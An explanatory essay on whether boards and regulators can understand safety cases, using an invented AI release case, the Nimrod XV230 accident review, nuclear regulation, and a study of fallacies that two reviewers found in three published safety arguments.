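# Can decision-makers understand the safety cases offered for AI systems?

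## What a safety case is and what it takes to understand one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and oil platforms, and since about 2024 AI companies have taken up the idea for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments about other properties, such as security. People write safety cases to help someone decide whether to start a reactor, buy an aircraft or release a model. The person deciding is often a company director or public official who has never worked in safety engineering or machine learning but must understand the argument well enough to act on it.

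*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) explains why the definition includes the word "acceptably" and mentions a setting. Absolute safety is unattainable, so a safety case has to show that the system is safe enough by some stated measure of tolerable risk. The setting matters because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong place (Kelly's example is a house brick). Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, also wants a safety case to contain both argument and evidence, because an argument is unfounded without evidence, and readers are left guessing what the evidence shows if no argument explains it. Kelly reports that this second failing is common, with authors supplying hundreds of pages of failure analysis but doing little to explain how it bears on safety.

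Safety cases began in Britain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the nuclear industry. They spread after accidents such as the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Before then, regulators had mostly written detailed rules and checked that operators followed them. The new approach required operators to make their own case for safety. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces the explicit argument in a safety case to a problem British engineers faced in the late 1970s, when they had no good way to fit computers into the case for a reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system. Even after that, most safety cases set out their arguments in long prose, and reviewers had to annotate and cross-reference the text to find the reasoning. The diagrams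 of the 1990s were an attempt to make the reasoning easier to find.

### Who writes, reviews and approves one

According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the developer usually writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator uses it. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and uses it.

*Transferable Safety* (Eaton, 2013) explains that when the UK Civil Aviation Authority approves a safety case, the applicant still carries the risk. The regulator may approve a change only on what the delivered case justifies, and it may not repair the argument itself. It may reject a case that is flawed or incomplete, or that contradicts something it knows. The regulator is also trying to find out whether the applicant understands what makes the system safe, so the case serves as evidence of the applicant's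 thinking. The UK's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), takes a similar position. Under *Safety cases*, ONR's guide for its inspectors, the organisation that holds the legal duty owns the case and must understand its assumptions and limits, even where contractors did the work. ONR also asks for a case "understandable by all of its users", and for openness about any use of AI in drafting it.

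Companies have so far written AI safety cases mainly for release. Feakins and colleagues think this is a mistake, since in other industries work on the case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made over years, and test flights are only one part of the argument for its safety. The criticism seems fair, but a board or an official is most likely to see the document at release, so the example below is a release case.

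### The parts of the diagram

The two dominant notations for safety cases are the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at York developed in the early 1990s, and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which came from Adelard, a British safety consultancy. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a UK professional network, maintains the reference text for GSN, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

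| GSN element | Shape | Content | Nearest CAE equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim that the reader is to accept | Claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How a claim breaks down into smaller claims | Argument |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Evidence |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Definitions and limits of scope | None among the basic three |
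| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left deliberately without support | Side-claim attached to an argument |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for a claim or a strategy | Text within the argument |

In GSN, a line with a solid arrowhead between two boxes means that one supports the other, and a hollow arrowhead means that one supplies context for the other. A hollow diamond under a box marks an argument that the author has not developed yet. GSN arrows point from a claim down to its support, while CAE arrows point from the support up to the claim, which can confuse readers who move between the two.

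Rushby regards CAE and GSN as similar notations, but thinks CAE authors put more effort into justifying each step and GSN authors put more into the argument's overall structure. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose CAE for *Safety case template for frontier AI* because it has fewer symbols and they expected readers who had never seen either notation. Their template adds defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning.

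### A small example

Suppose a developer wants to release an AI model, here called Model M. The model and all the numbers are invented. In GSN the argument would have these elements, with indentation standing in for the lines:

- Goal G1: Model M is acceptably safe to release to the public.
  - Context C1: Customers can reach Model M only through the developer's paid online service. The developer's risk policy defines "acceptably safe".
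  - Strategy S1: Argue over each serious route to harm that the developer has identified.
  - Assumption A1: The developer has identified every serious route to harm.
    - Goal G2: Model M gives unskilled attackers no significant help in breaking into computer systems.
      - Solution Sn1: Report on a hacking test suite. Model M solved 4 of 50 tasks; trainee security analysts solved 15.
    - Goal G3: The service blocks requests for help with chemical or biological weapons.
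      - Solution Sn2: Report by outside testers, who sent 2,000 such requests to the finished service. It blocked 1,994.
    - Goal G4: Outsiders cannot copy Model M from the developer's servers.
      - Solution Sn3: Report by a security firm that spent 30 days trying to do so and failed.

(SCSC would want the solutions shorter, as bare references to the reports. The results are here so that the example stands on its own.)

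Holloway, a NASA researcher, showed in 2008 that the same argument can go into several written forms. Holloway, in *Safety Case Notations*, took one GSN diagram and rewrote it as ordinary prose, as prose with labels, as an outline, as a geometry-style proof and in the style of a programming language. Model M's case in ordinary prose is short:

> Under our risk policy's definition, Model M is acceptably safe to release through our paid online service because we have dealt with each serious route to harm we have identified. Model M gives unskilled attackers no significant help in breaking into computer systems, since it solved only 4 of 50 tasks in a hacking test suite, where trainee analysts solved 15. The service blocks requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, and stopped 1,994 of the 2,000 that outside testers sent. Outsiders cannot copy the model from our servers; a security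 firm tried for 30 days and failed. We assume there are no other serious routes to harm.

Both versions leave out the same step. The claim about hacking concerns what attackers could do with Model M in the world, but the evidence comes from 50 test tasks. To accept the claim, the reader has to believe that the tasks resemble real break-ins and that the testers pushed the model as hard as an attacker would, with similar tools and as many attempts. Goemans and colleagues call this kind of step substitution, and their template states the belief behind it as a separate claim, which somebody then has to support. Here the diagram has only a line at that point and the paragraph has only a colon, so a hurried reader can easily miss the gap. The other two sub-claims also go slightly beyond their evidence, since real attackers may be more patient than hired ones, but for those the testers worked on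 the actual service and servers.

SCSC calls this error a "leap of faith". In the standard's example, an author claims that a factory press is acceptably safe and supports this only by saying that a cage surrounds the drive belts. The reader needs an intermediate step explaining that the press could trap an operator's hands and that the cage addresses this hazard.

Experienced authors leave such gaps too. Feakins and colleagues point out that in the template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim about novel kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Goemans and colleagues do explain in their text what each piece of evidence is for (monitoring for new attacks, revising the case, responding to what turns up), so the gap is at least partly one of presentation. With Model M, the diagram looks the same whether the developer has a careful study of how well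 the tasks match real hacking and forgot to cite it, or nobody ever asked how well they match.

### Four things a reader may or may not manage

"Understanding" the case for Model M could mean reading the notation, following the argument, judging whether the evidence supports the claims, or deciding what to do. A reader can be good at one of these and poor at the next. They roughly match the review procedure in SCSC's standard, in which reviewers first make sure they comprehend the case, then check its form and look for missing explanation, and then criticize the argument and audit the evidence. SCSC orders most of these steps by difficulty as well as necessity, because the later ones take more knowledge of the field.

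Reading the notation means knowing that a circle refers to evidence and that an oval marked A is something the author has chosen not to support. This is easy to test by showing people the diagram, asking which statements have evidence beneath them and which one the author takes on trust, and marking the answers against a key. Reading the notation is a little harder than it sounds, since experts have disagreed about some of the symbols. Rushby, drawing on work by Patrick Graydon, describes three readings of the context box: a claim that the system matches its description, extra information, or a definition. Readers of the prose version don't need to know the notation.

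Someone who follows the argument can say what depends on what. If a thief could copy Model M, for example, the top claim would lose its support, because the argument needs all three sub-claims, each of which closes off a different route to harm. A reader who took them for three layers of protection, any one of which would do, might wrongly conclude that the top claim survives. Readers learn that all three are needed from the strategy box, which GSN lets authors leave out. Rushby objects that different readers will then fill in different reasoning, and Model M's case without its strategy box illustrates the problem. Questions that begin "suppose this were false" test this level of understanding well, because a reader can't answer them by copying words off the page. A harder question is what happens if the assumption fails while all three sub-claims hold. The top claim then loses its support,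 though every piece of evidence is still sound.

A reader could answer every question so far correctly without judging whether the evidence is any good or noticing the missing step. Judging the evidence means asking whether 4 out of 50 is a reason to believe the claim about attackers. SCSC lists things to check, including coverage (does the evidence support the whole claim?), relevance (did the testers use this version of the model or an earlier one?) and independence (do two reports share a flawed starting point?). It also separates two ways of attacking an argument. A rebuttal is evidence for the opposite conclusion, such as a police report of a novice who broke into a hospital network with Model M's help. An undercutting fact shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is true. SCSC's example is a driver doing 80 miles an hour, who seems to be speeding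 until one learns that the road is private. For Model M, it might be that the testers allowed one attempt per task, when an attacker could make a thousand.

Testing this third level is harder because there is often no answer key. These arguments are inductive: the evidence makes the conclusion more likely without proving it, and Rushby finds no generally accepted method for grading their strength. The practical solution is to plant flaws in a reasonably sound case, by removing a step or swapping in an irrelevant report, and count how many each reader finds. The experimenter should also count false alarms on unaltered steps, because otherwise a reader who objects to everything would score highest.

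The decision also depends on matters outside the document. A board can approve the release, refuse it, limit it (to vetted customers, say) or send the case back. Goemans and colleagues treat the acceptable level of risk as a value judgement that depends partly on the system's benefits, and they leave it outside their template. Two directors could therefore both understand the case for Model M, agree entirely about the evidence, and still vote differently. An experimenter can test whether the decision responds to the case by giving one group the version with the missing step and another group a version that fills it with good evidence. If both groups approve at the same rate and attach the same conditions, the missing step did not affect their decisions. Under the Civil Aviation Authority's rule, a reader who spots the gap should ask the developer to fill it, and should not approve the release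 on a guess that it could be filled.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists five abilities that would show a decision-maker's understanding: explaining, reasoning, predicting, challenging and revising. Most of the tests just described require at least one of these abilities.

### Calibration

Readers can also be wrong about how much they have understood. Calibration is the match between how confident a reader is and how often that reader is right. Suppose a director answers 20 questions about Model M's case, says "90% sure" each time, and gets 12 right. That is 60% correct at 90% confidence, so the director is overconfident by 30 percentage points. In general, with a stated confidence *pᵢ* for each of *N* answers, and *oᵢ* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

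overconfidence = (Σ*pᵢ* − Σ*oᵢ*) / *N*.

A positive number means too much confidence and a negative one too little. The measure doesn't capture how much the reader knows. Somebody who gets half the questions right and claims to be 50% sure is perfectly calibrated but knows fairly little. That person is probably a safer board member than the director in the example, because they will ask for help.

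Experimenters can collect these figures at every level by asking for a percentage after each answer. They should keep the results for each level separate, because an average could hide that a reader is underconfident about the symbols and overconfident about the evidence. At the first three levels, they can score answers against a key or a planted flaw. They usually can't score the decision itself, because a board may approve only a few models a year, serious accidents are rare, and a badly reasoned approval will mostly turn out well by luck. A good record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that the people approving understood what they read.

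### The claim that diagrams improve comprehension

Kelly, an advocate of GSN, writes that the main benefit companies report after adopting it is that it "improves the comprehension of the safety argument" among all the key people involved, which leads to better discussion and quicker agreement. SCSC's introductory web page, *What is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)?*, repeats this almost word for word. The 2021 standard says more cautiously that an explicit approach such as GSN "can improve comprehension", and it warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

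Kelly supports the claim with the experience of companies that chose to use GSN and a list of projects that runs from the Eurofighter to the London Underground. This is some evidence, but companies that disliked the notation would presumably not be on the list, and Kelly does not measure anybody's comprehension. The people Kelly names are system developers, safety engineers, independent assessors and certification authorities, who all work with technical arguments for a living. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) has a much longer list of people with an interest in such a case, including insurers, shareholders, lawyers and members of the public, and says the intended readers should be able to understand the document. GSN could help engineers understand a safety case without helping a non-executive director.

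There are reasons to doubt that diagrams make safety cases easier to understand, even for engineers. Holloway thinks GSN almost certainly helps people who like pictures, but he expects it to confuse or put off people who, like him, prefer words. He adds that the clearest safety case he and his colleagues had seen in earlier work was in prose. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), an interview study, found that 17 of 19 practitioners had used structured notations. Many said the notations helped them organise information, but four had complaints, including that the details of the notation distract from the argument. Organising information mostly helps the author and may not help the reader. Rushby wonders whether diagrams still help once a case grows to realistic size. Model M's case has ten elements and fits on a page, but real cases are far larger.

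To test whether diagrams help readers understand a safety case, one would give some readers an argument as a diagram and others the same argument as prose, with the same time to read it. Readers would be scored separately on following the argument, judging the evidence and deciding. If advocates of diagrams are right, readers of the diagram should do better even after spending some of their time on the symbols, whether they are engineers, directors or officials. The test should also record readers' confidence, because a tidy diagram could make people surer of the argument without helping them find its flaws. For someone about to approve a release, that would be worse than no effect. Holloway remarked in 2008 that apparently no one had done such a comparison, probably because it is so hard to design, and there are still few direct tests.

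## The Nimrod safety case and the people who approved it

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. The crew could not reach the fire in the lower fuselage, and no automatic system could put it out. The aircraft exploded and all 14 people on board died. It was Britain's largest loss of service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. It covered the hazard that destroyed XV230, and MOD staff had graded that hazard "Tolerable".

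The Defence Secretary ordered an independent review in December 2007, whose subjects included the safety case, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the review and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He had no statutory powers and worked in MOD offices with some MOD staff, but Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thinks the conclusions leave no doubt about his independence. Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name. The Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, sets out what each organisation did.

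### The hazard

Three design changes had made it possible for fuel to reach hot pipes. Around 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted a cross-feed duct, which carried hot air. Around 1979 British Aerospace added a duct for a supplementary cooling pack, and around 1989 it fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in flight. The ducts ran through a compartment called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, and fuel that got into the bay could touch pipes at 400 degrees.

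Enemy forces cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so nobody can be certain where the fuel came from. Haddon-Cave thought the most likely source was an overflow during refuelling, followed by a leaking fuel coupling. He had no doubt that the ducts ignited the fuel. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* records the reply of BAE Systems, the successor to both manufacturers, that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined". That may be true of the fuel's source, but the verdict on the safety case hardly depends on it, because fuel from either source would have met the same hot ducts, and a sound safety case would have dealt with that danger.

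### From handover to signature

Work on the safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. In September 2002, new regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. BAE Systems wrote the first two phases, and the MOD's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed the aircraft in service, did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". An open hazard still needs work before anyone can say the risk is under control, and an unclassified one has no agreed rating. Some hazards were in both groups, including Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the ducts, so the total is less than 70%. Many of the unfinished entries carried only a vague recommendation for more work. Haddon-Cave also found the work full of errors of fact, analysis and risk rating.

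The customer and the adviser heard a different story. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave them the impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave concluded in the Review that the company deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open. In a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he adds that the signing-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. (He had recommended in the Review that the MOD discourage PowerPoint, because slides lead people to watch when they should be thinking.)

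Haddon-Cave blames both the project team and QinetiQ for not checking the reports behind the slides, which implies that a careful reader could have found the gap. The project team had given a fairly junior person the job of managing the safety case with too little supervision, did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully, and never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. QinetiQ had not settled what its role as adviser was. It sent someone badly briefed to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions there, and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

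The project team probably accepted the case because its members already believed the aircraft was safe, the manufacturer had told them the work was done, and their adviser, QinetiQ, was present. QinetiQ's own reasons for accepting it are less clear. Haddon-Cave calls its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant", and an adviser with an undefined role can easily assume that checking is somebody else's job.

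The fatal grading came in the third phase, when the project team had to rate the hazards that BAE Systems had left and rated H73 "Tolerable". Such ratings usually combine how bad an accident would be with how likely it is, so a fire that would kill everyone on board can be rated tolerable only if somebody judges it very unlikely. Group Captain George Baber, who led the team, said in evidence after the crash that the analysis had graded an explosion in the dry bay "improbable". Army Technology reported him as saying that the grade should have been higher, which would have led to further action. In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, the cooling-pack duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a "wake up call".

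In the speech, Haddon-Cave describes the case as "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturers. His earlier account in the Review is more exact, and it suggests that outsourcing was only part of the problem. The contractor left the hazard without a rating, and MOD staff then gave it the wrong one in a third phase of the work.

### Which causes were failures of understanding

The people who approved the Nimrod safety case had mostly not tried to read and understand it. This makes it weaker evidence than it looks that nobody can understand a safety case, although people often cite it to show this. The approvers did not need to be engineers to notice that two in five hazards were still open, because they only had to count entries. The Review shows quite clearly that an outsider cannot tell from a signature whether the signer has read the case. It provides less evidence about how well a willing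 reader would have understood it.

The assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, comes closest to a real misjudgement of evidence. The flying record was some evidence of safety, but the refuelling equipment had been a permanent part of the aircraft for only about half that time, and the RAF had been using its Nimrods much more heavily since the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The early flights therefore tested a differently equipped aircraft in lighter use. There had also been fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which people came to treat as normal because nothing terrible followed. Anyone who counted the whole record in favour of the 2004 aircraft had overlooked whether the evidence was relevant, a question on the Safety-Critical Systems Club's checklist for reviewers. The assumption also gave people a reason not to read the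 safety case, since they thought they already knew its conclusion.

Length and obscure language make safety cases harder to understand. Haddon-Cave describes military safety cases as long and repetitive, giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He says consultants padded them partly to justify the invoice and partly for what he calls the "thud factor". But these complaints are about military safety cases in general, and it is hard to say how much they explain what happened with Nimrod. QinetiQ had not read the reports, so their contents cannot have confused it. Their length may plausibly have put people off starting, but in the Review's summary Haddon-Cave attributes the project team's failure to sloppiness and complacency.

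The organisational choice to outsource a safety case can leave both its writers and its readers ignorant. The people who flew and repaired Nimrods at RAF Kinloss knew how the aircraft behaved in use, but they had no part in drawing up the case, and very few of them knew it existed. BAE Systems had the drawings but lacked that experience, and the project team, by paying someone else to do the analysis, missed the chance to learn from doing it. Haddon-Cave wrote that the team "outsourced its thinking". A better-written report would have only partly helped the team, because some of what it needed to know was known to people at Kinloss and not to the report's writers.

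Relying on another party's check creates a different problem, because each party might have understood the reports but seen no need to open them. Suppose a competent reviewer has a 30% chance (an invented figure) of missing a hazard like H73. Two reviewers working independently will both miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). If the second reviewer signs because the first one has, the chance goes back up to 30%, and if neither reads anything, it is 100%. The approval page shows two signatures in every case. Careful reviewers can also disagree about the same document, which is another reason to have two, but only if both read it.

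Anyone who left the handover meeting believing that BAE Systems had finished the work had understood its misleading statements as the company intended. Clearer slides would have made things worse by conveying that false impression more effectively. Asking how many hazards were still open would have been a better defence, because the speaker would have had to either make a damaging admission or lie outright. The MOD calls a buyer that knows enough to ask such questions an "intelligent customer", and Haddon-Cave found that the project team did not act as one at any stage.

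Haddon-Cave also describes a cause that has little to do with reading. Chapter 13 of the Review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes an organisation short of money and attention. The MOD's logistics branch had to cut its output costs by 20% between 2000 and 2005/06, while one reorganisation followed another. The MOD abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF, and full airworthiness audits died out. Baber told Haddon-Cave that he felt "abandoned" when a senior tier of supervision above him disappeared. An airworthiness team had warned in 1998 that falling resources and rising demands put the Nimrod fleet's safety at risk, but notes of a meeting that September dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave thinks the pressure partly explains why the project team's leaders gave the safety case so little attention, though he does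 not excuse them. If that is right, the leaders needed more time and better supervision at least as much as a shorter document.

### "Paper safety" and the six principles

Haddon-Cave calls the general condition "paper safety", a culture in which an organisation declares its equipment safe in documents but neglects the equipment itself. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had already heard similar evidence about railway safety cases: too much bureaucratic detail, too much reliance on outside experts, and audits that checked the paperwork but not the railway. A former railway inspector told that inquiry that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

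Even so, Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to keep safety cases, which he regards as invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended a single, concise "Risk Case" for each type of aircraft, backed by one register of risks. He wanted the new name to remind people that their job is to manage risk, because he thought the old one led them to assume safety. The regulator and the armed services would write the Risk Case themselves, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers. It would follow six principles, whose initials spell SHAPED.

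| Principle | Complaint it seems to answer | What an experimenter could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Succinct | Long, repetitive documents that bury the main hazards | Whether readers can name the worst hazards after a fixed time |
| Home-grown | Consultants with little practical knowledge of the aircraft | How many known hazards in-house and outside authors each find |
| Accessible | Cases kept where front-line staff cannot get at them | Whether crews can find the part that affects their work |
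| Proportionate | Cost and effort out of scale with the risk | Whether pages and hours go to the most serious hazards |
| Easy to understand | Obscure language | How accurately readers can say what supports each claim |
| Document-lite | Paperwork produced only for compliance | Whether staff still use the case a year after approval |

The principles are sensible, but in the speech Haddon-Cave supports them only with his own investigation, Lord Cullen's evidence and the views of safety engineers at the University of York. None of this compares readers of a SHAPED case with readers of an ordinary one. More than ten years after the accident, researchers still lacked a method for testing whether safety cases work in general. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli and colleagues ask how safety cases are supposed to meet their users' needs, and which research methods could feasibly show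 that they do.

Part of a test would be easy to set up. An experimenter could take a long safety case with a known share of open hazards and write a short version with the same content. Readers of each version would get the same amount of time to say how many hazards are open, which is the worst, and whether they would sign the case. "Home-grown" is harder to test because it concerns who writes the case, so the experimenter would have to compare whole organisations that differ in many other ways.

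The experiment would need a third group, whose short version leaves out the open hazards, because none of the six principles requires a safety case to be accurate or to say what its authors have not yet done. A slide presentation is succinct, light on documents and presumably easy to follow, and the one used at the Nimrod handover helped two organisations to sign off a seriously defective piece of work. Haddon-Cave surely took honesty for granted, and elsewhere in the speech he asks for safety cases that show their workings. But a manager who used the six principles as a checklist could approve an inaccurate document because it was short and clear.

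The York engineers come closer to closing this gap. John McDermid and Tim Kelly argued that a safety case should try to show that "the risks are controlled", a more modest claim than that the system is safe, and should mark where more work is needed. They also wanted better ways of explaining risk to senior management. Kelly has published a list of traps for authors of safety cases to avoid, which Haddon-Cave recommends. One trap is a box in a GSN diagram with the claim that all identified hazards "have been acceptably mitigated", citing the hazard log as evidence. A director who accepts the box without opening the log would not learn that 40% of the entries were open. Another is the "illusion of pictures", in which large coloured diagrams make both their authors and their viewers overconfident. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN drawings several feet long, and he fears that a diagram headed by the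 claim that the system is safe can become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The MOD adopted some of the recommendations. DE&S, its equipment and support organisation, counts the creation of an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, among the most significant results of the Review. But the regulator's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still uses the name "safety case". It makes the operator responsible for identifying and managing the risks, on the ground that the operator understands the system. This keeps the idea of home-grown work but drops Haddon-Cave's proposal that the regulator own the document. Dropping that proposal is probably an improvement, since a regulator would find it awkward to reject a safety case it owned.

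### The same problem in nuclear regulation

ONR, the nuclear regulator, drew on Nimrod in its guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), which has an appendix on the shortcomings and traps the Review identified. According to the main text, the primary purpose of a safety case is to give the organisation that runs a plant the information it needs to run it safely. Getting permission from the regulator is secondary. The case should be "useable", and ONR asks elsewhere that it also be understandable and clearly owned.

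ONR gives "useable" a practical meaning. A nuclear safety case has to identify the limits within which operators must keep the plant, and the inspections, maintenance and tests on which the argument depends. Inspectors should look for assurance that the operator has identified all of these requirements and can trace each one to the plant itself. They can check this without testing anybody's comprehension. For example, if the argument depends on a monthly valve test, they can check whether the test is in the maintenance schedule. On the Nimrod, someone making this kind of check might have asked what kept fuel away from the hot ducts, and who was making sure that it still did.

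ONR also expects a case to be "accurate, objective and demonstrably complete for its intended purpose", which the six principles leave out. A complete case is hard to keep short, because ONR uses the term "safety case" for all of an operator's safety documentation, and a nuclear site has a lot of it. ONR's answer is a hierarchy of documents with a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence, so that readers can start at the top and go into more detail only where necessary. ONR does not prescribe a format or a level of detail, so an operator can write a short, readable top document or a very long one to avoid leaving something out.

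In 2025 a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton approached the same subject from the standpoint of cost. The Prime Minister had asked for radical reforms to improve the delivery of nuclear energy without compromising safety (Fingleton, 2025, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*). The taskforce made 47 recommendations, all of which the UK government has accepted in principle. Recommendation 5 is a "safety case reset". In a discussion reported by S&P Global, Finnerty, ONR's chief nuclear inspector, described this as removing unnecessary complexity and duplication so that regulation is more proportionate to risk. He put it among the less definitive recommendations and said that both regulators and industry would have to change their mindset. Nuclear Engineering International's *A catalyst for change* discusses a review, apparently Fingleton's, that treats the disproportionate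 size and complexity of nuclear safety cases as a key issue, and suggests that site operators look for simpler and more standardised processes.

Fingleton and Haddon-Cave both want shorter safety cases, but for different reasons. Haddon-Cave thought their length hid danger from the people in charge, while Fingleton was asked to help Britain build nuclear plants without making them less safe. Removing duplicated text would very likely serve both aims. But an operator mainly trying to save money would first cut whatever is expensive to produce, such as a fresh analysis of how an old plant has aged. If it wanted its directors to understand the plant, it would instead pay for that analysis and put the result on the first page.

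## Two reviewers reading the same three safety cases

The people who signed off the Nimrod safety case had mostly not read it. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), a small American study by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, gives some idea of what happens when people do read one. Two of the paper's four authors separately looked for fallacies in the same three published safety cases, then compared their findings. A fallacy here is a step of reasoning that fails to support its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. The two reviewers found many fallacies, but mostly different ones.

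The group, from the University of Virginia and NASA, was compiling a list of common fallacies and used two reviewers to make it more complete, so the figures on agreement are a by-product. The reviewers judged only the form of the arguments, so a long list of fallacies doesn't mean the system was dangerous.

### What they read

The group found eight publicly available safety arguments from fields including car-making, commuter rail and nuclear engineering. It picked three that people without expertise in the field could follow, which probably made the reading easier than usual.

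One of the three safety cases was Eurocontrol's, for halving the vertical distance between aircraft at cruising height to 1,000 feet. Eurocontrol coordinates air traffic across Europe and wanted to make room for more planes. Before the change took effect, Emma Kelly reported for FlightGlobal that Eurocontrol expected up to 20% more capacity in some sectors, and that it listed finishing the safety case on time as one of three risks to the go-ahead. The case was written in prose with a GSN version in an appendix, and the reviewers read only the nine pages of GSN.

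Another was a preliminary study for a single safety case covering all the airspace of Eurocontrol's member states, rather than separate organisations. The reviewers read two pages of diagrams setting out two alternative arguments that "the airspace is safe". One went area by area and the other through the rules of air traffic management.

The remaining case came from Nagra, the Swiss body responsible for disposing of radioactive waste. Nagra argued that a rock formation called the Opalinus Clay is stable enough for a waste store to meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years. This case was 22 pages of bulleted prose.

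Both reviewers knew at least the basics of fallacious reasoning from philosophy. Each highlighted passages that seemed faulty and wrote a short note explaining why. They then pooled their notes and, with no one else to settle disputes, talked until they agreed on which ones described real fallacies.

| Safety case | Pages read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
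| Vertical separation | 9, diagrams | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Whole airspace | 2, diagrams | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Opalinus Clay | 22, prose | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The reviewers agreed on 45 fallacies across the three cases, but both had found only 8 of them (18%) before their discussion. As far as the published counts show, the discussion removed just one item, a complaint by Reviewer A about the Swiss case, so each reviewer evidently accepted nearly everything the other had found alone. They seem to have agreed fairly well about what bad reasoning is, at least after discussing it, and differed mainly in what they had noticed or chosen to write down.

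### Why the longer list was the less thorough one

In the vertical separation case, Reviewer B flagged 18 fallacies and Reviewer A flagged 15 because they treated a recurring faulty inference differently. B flagged it every time, while A flagged the first few instances and then chose to ignore the rest. B's higher count therefore doesn't mean that B read more carefully.

Greenwell and colleagues give enough detail to correct for this. The reviewers logged 16 uses of evidence that did not support the claim above it, and 15 of them repeated that single inference. B's 15 entries of this type must therefore be the 15 repeats, and A's 5 must be 4 of the repeats plus the one exception. If the repeated inference counts once, A found 12 different flaws, B found 4, and they shared only the repeated inference. Applying the same correction to the whole study leaves 31 flaws, of which A found 24 and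 B found 12.

B made more complaints than A about the vertical separation case, but a board that had hired only B would have missed 11 of the case's 15 known problems. The paper suggests that A found a greater variety of problems because A had more experience with logic and argumentation. That is plausible, but with only two reviewers, the difference could also be because A was more patient or had a better week.

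The reviewers had particular trouble agreeing about language. In the vertical separation case, each flagged two ambiguous passages, with none in common. They agreed more on the whole-airspace study, where both objected that neither argument dealt with controllers handing aircraft over to colleagues in the next region. These handovers can go wrong even if every region follows its safety rules.

### The flight-crew training example

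The repeated problem in the vertical separation case was evidence that did not bear on its claim. In the paper's example, the case gives four premises for the claim that there is enough direct evidence that the design of the flight-crew training is valid. Only one concerns whether the design is valid. The other three are that somebody has specified some aspect of the training programme, which does not show that the design is valid, because a fully specified programme can still train crews badly.

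The three premises would be reasonable support for a claim that the design is complete, since a course has to be specified before anyone can validate it. Under a claim about validity, though, they make one piece of support look like four.

A reader can also miss this kind of flaw and still pass one of the better tests, which is to ask what would follow if a premise were false. That question shows whether someone can follow the argument's structure. Here, a reader could answer that the claim would be in doubt, because an unspecified course can hardly be a valid one, and still think the argument was good. It works better to ask whether the training could still be useless if all three premises were true. It obviously could, because the premises are necessary for the claim but nowhere near sufficient. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues,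 2016) also lists this confusion among the fallacies of safety cases. Its example is an author who shows that engineers have dealt with the hazards but not that they identified all of them.

### Eight kinds of fallacy

Greenwell and colleagues built their list from five general catalogues of fallacies, each with 32 to 107 entries. They dropped the fallacies they thought unlikely to appear in a safety case, merged near-duplicates, and were left with 33.

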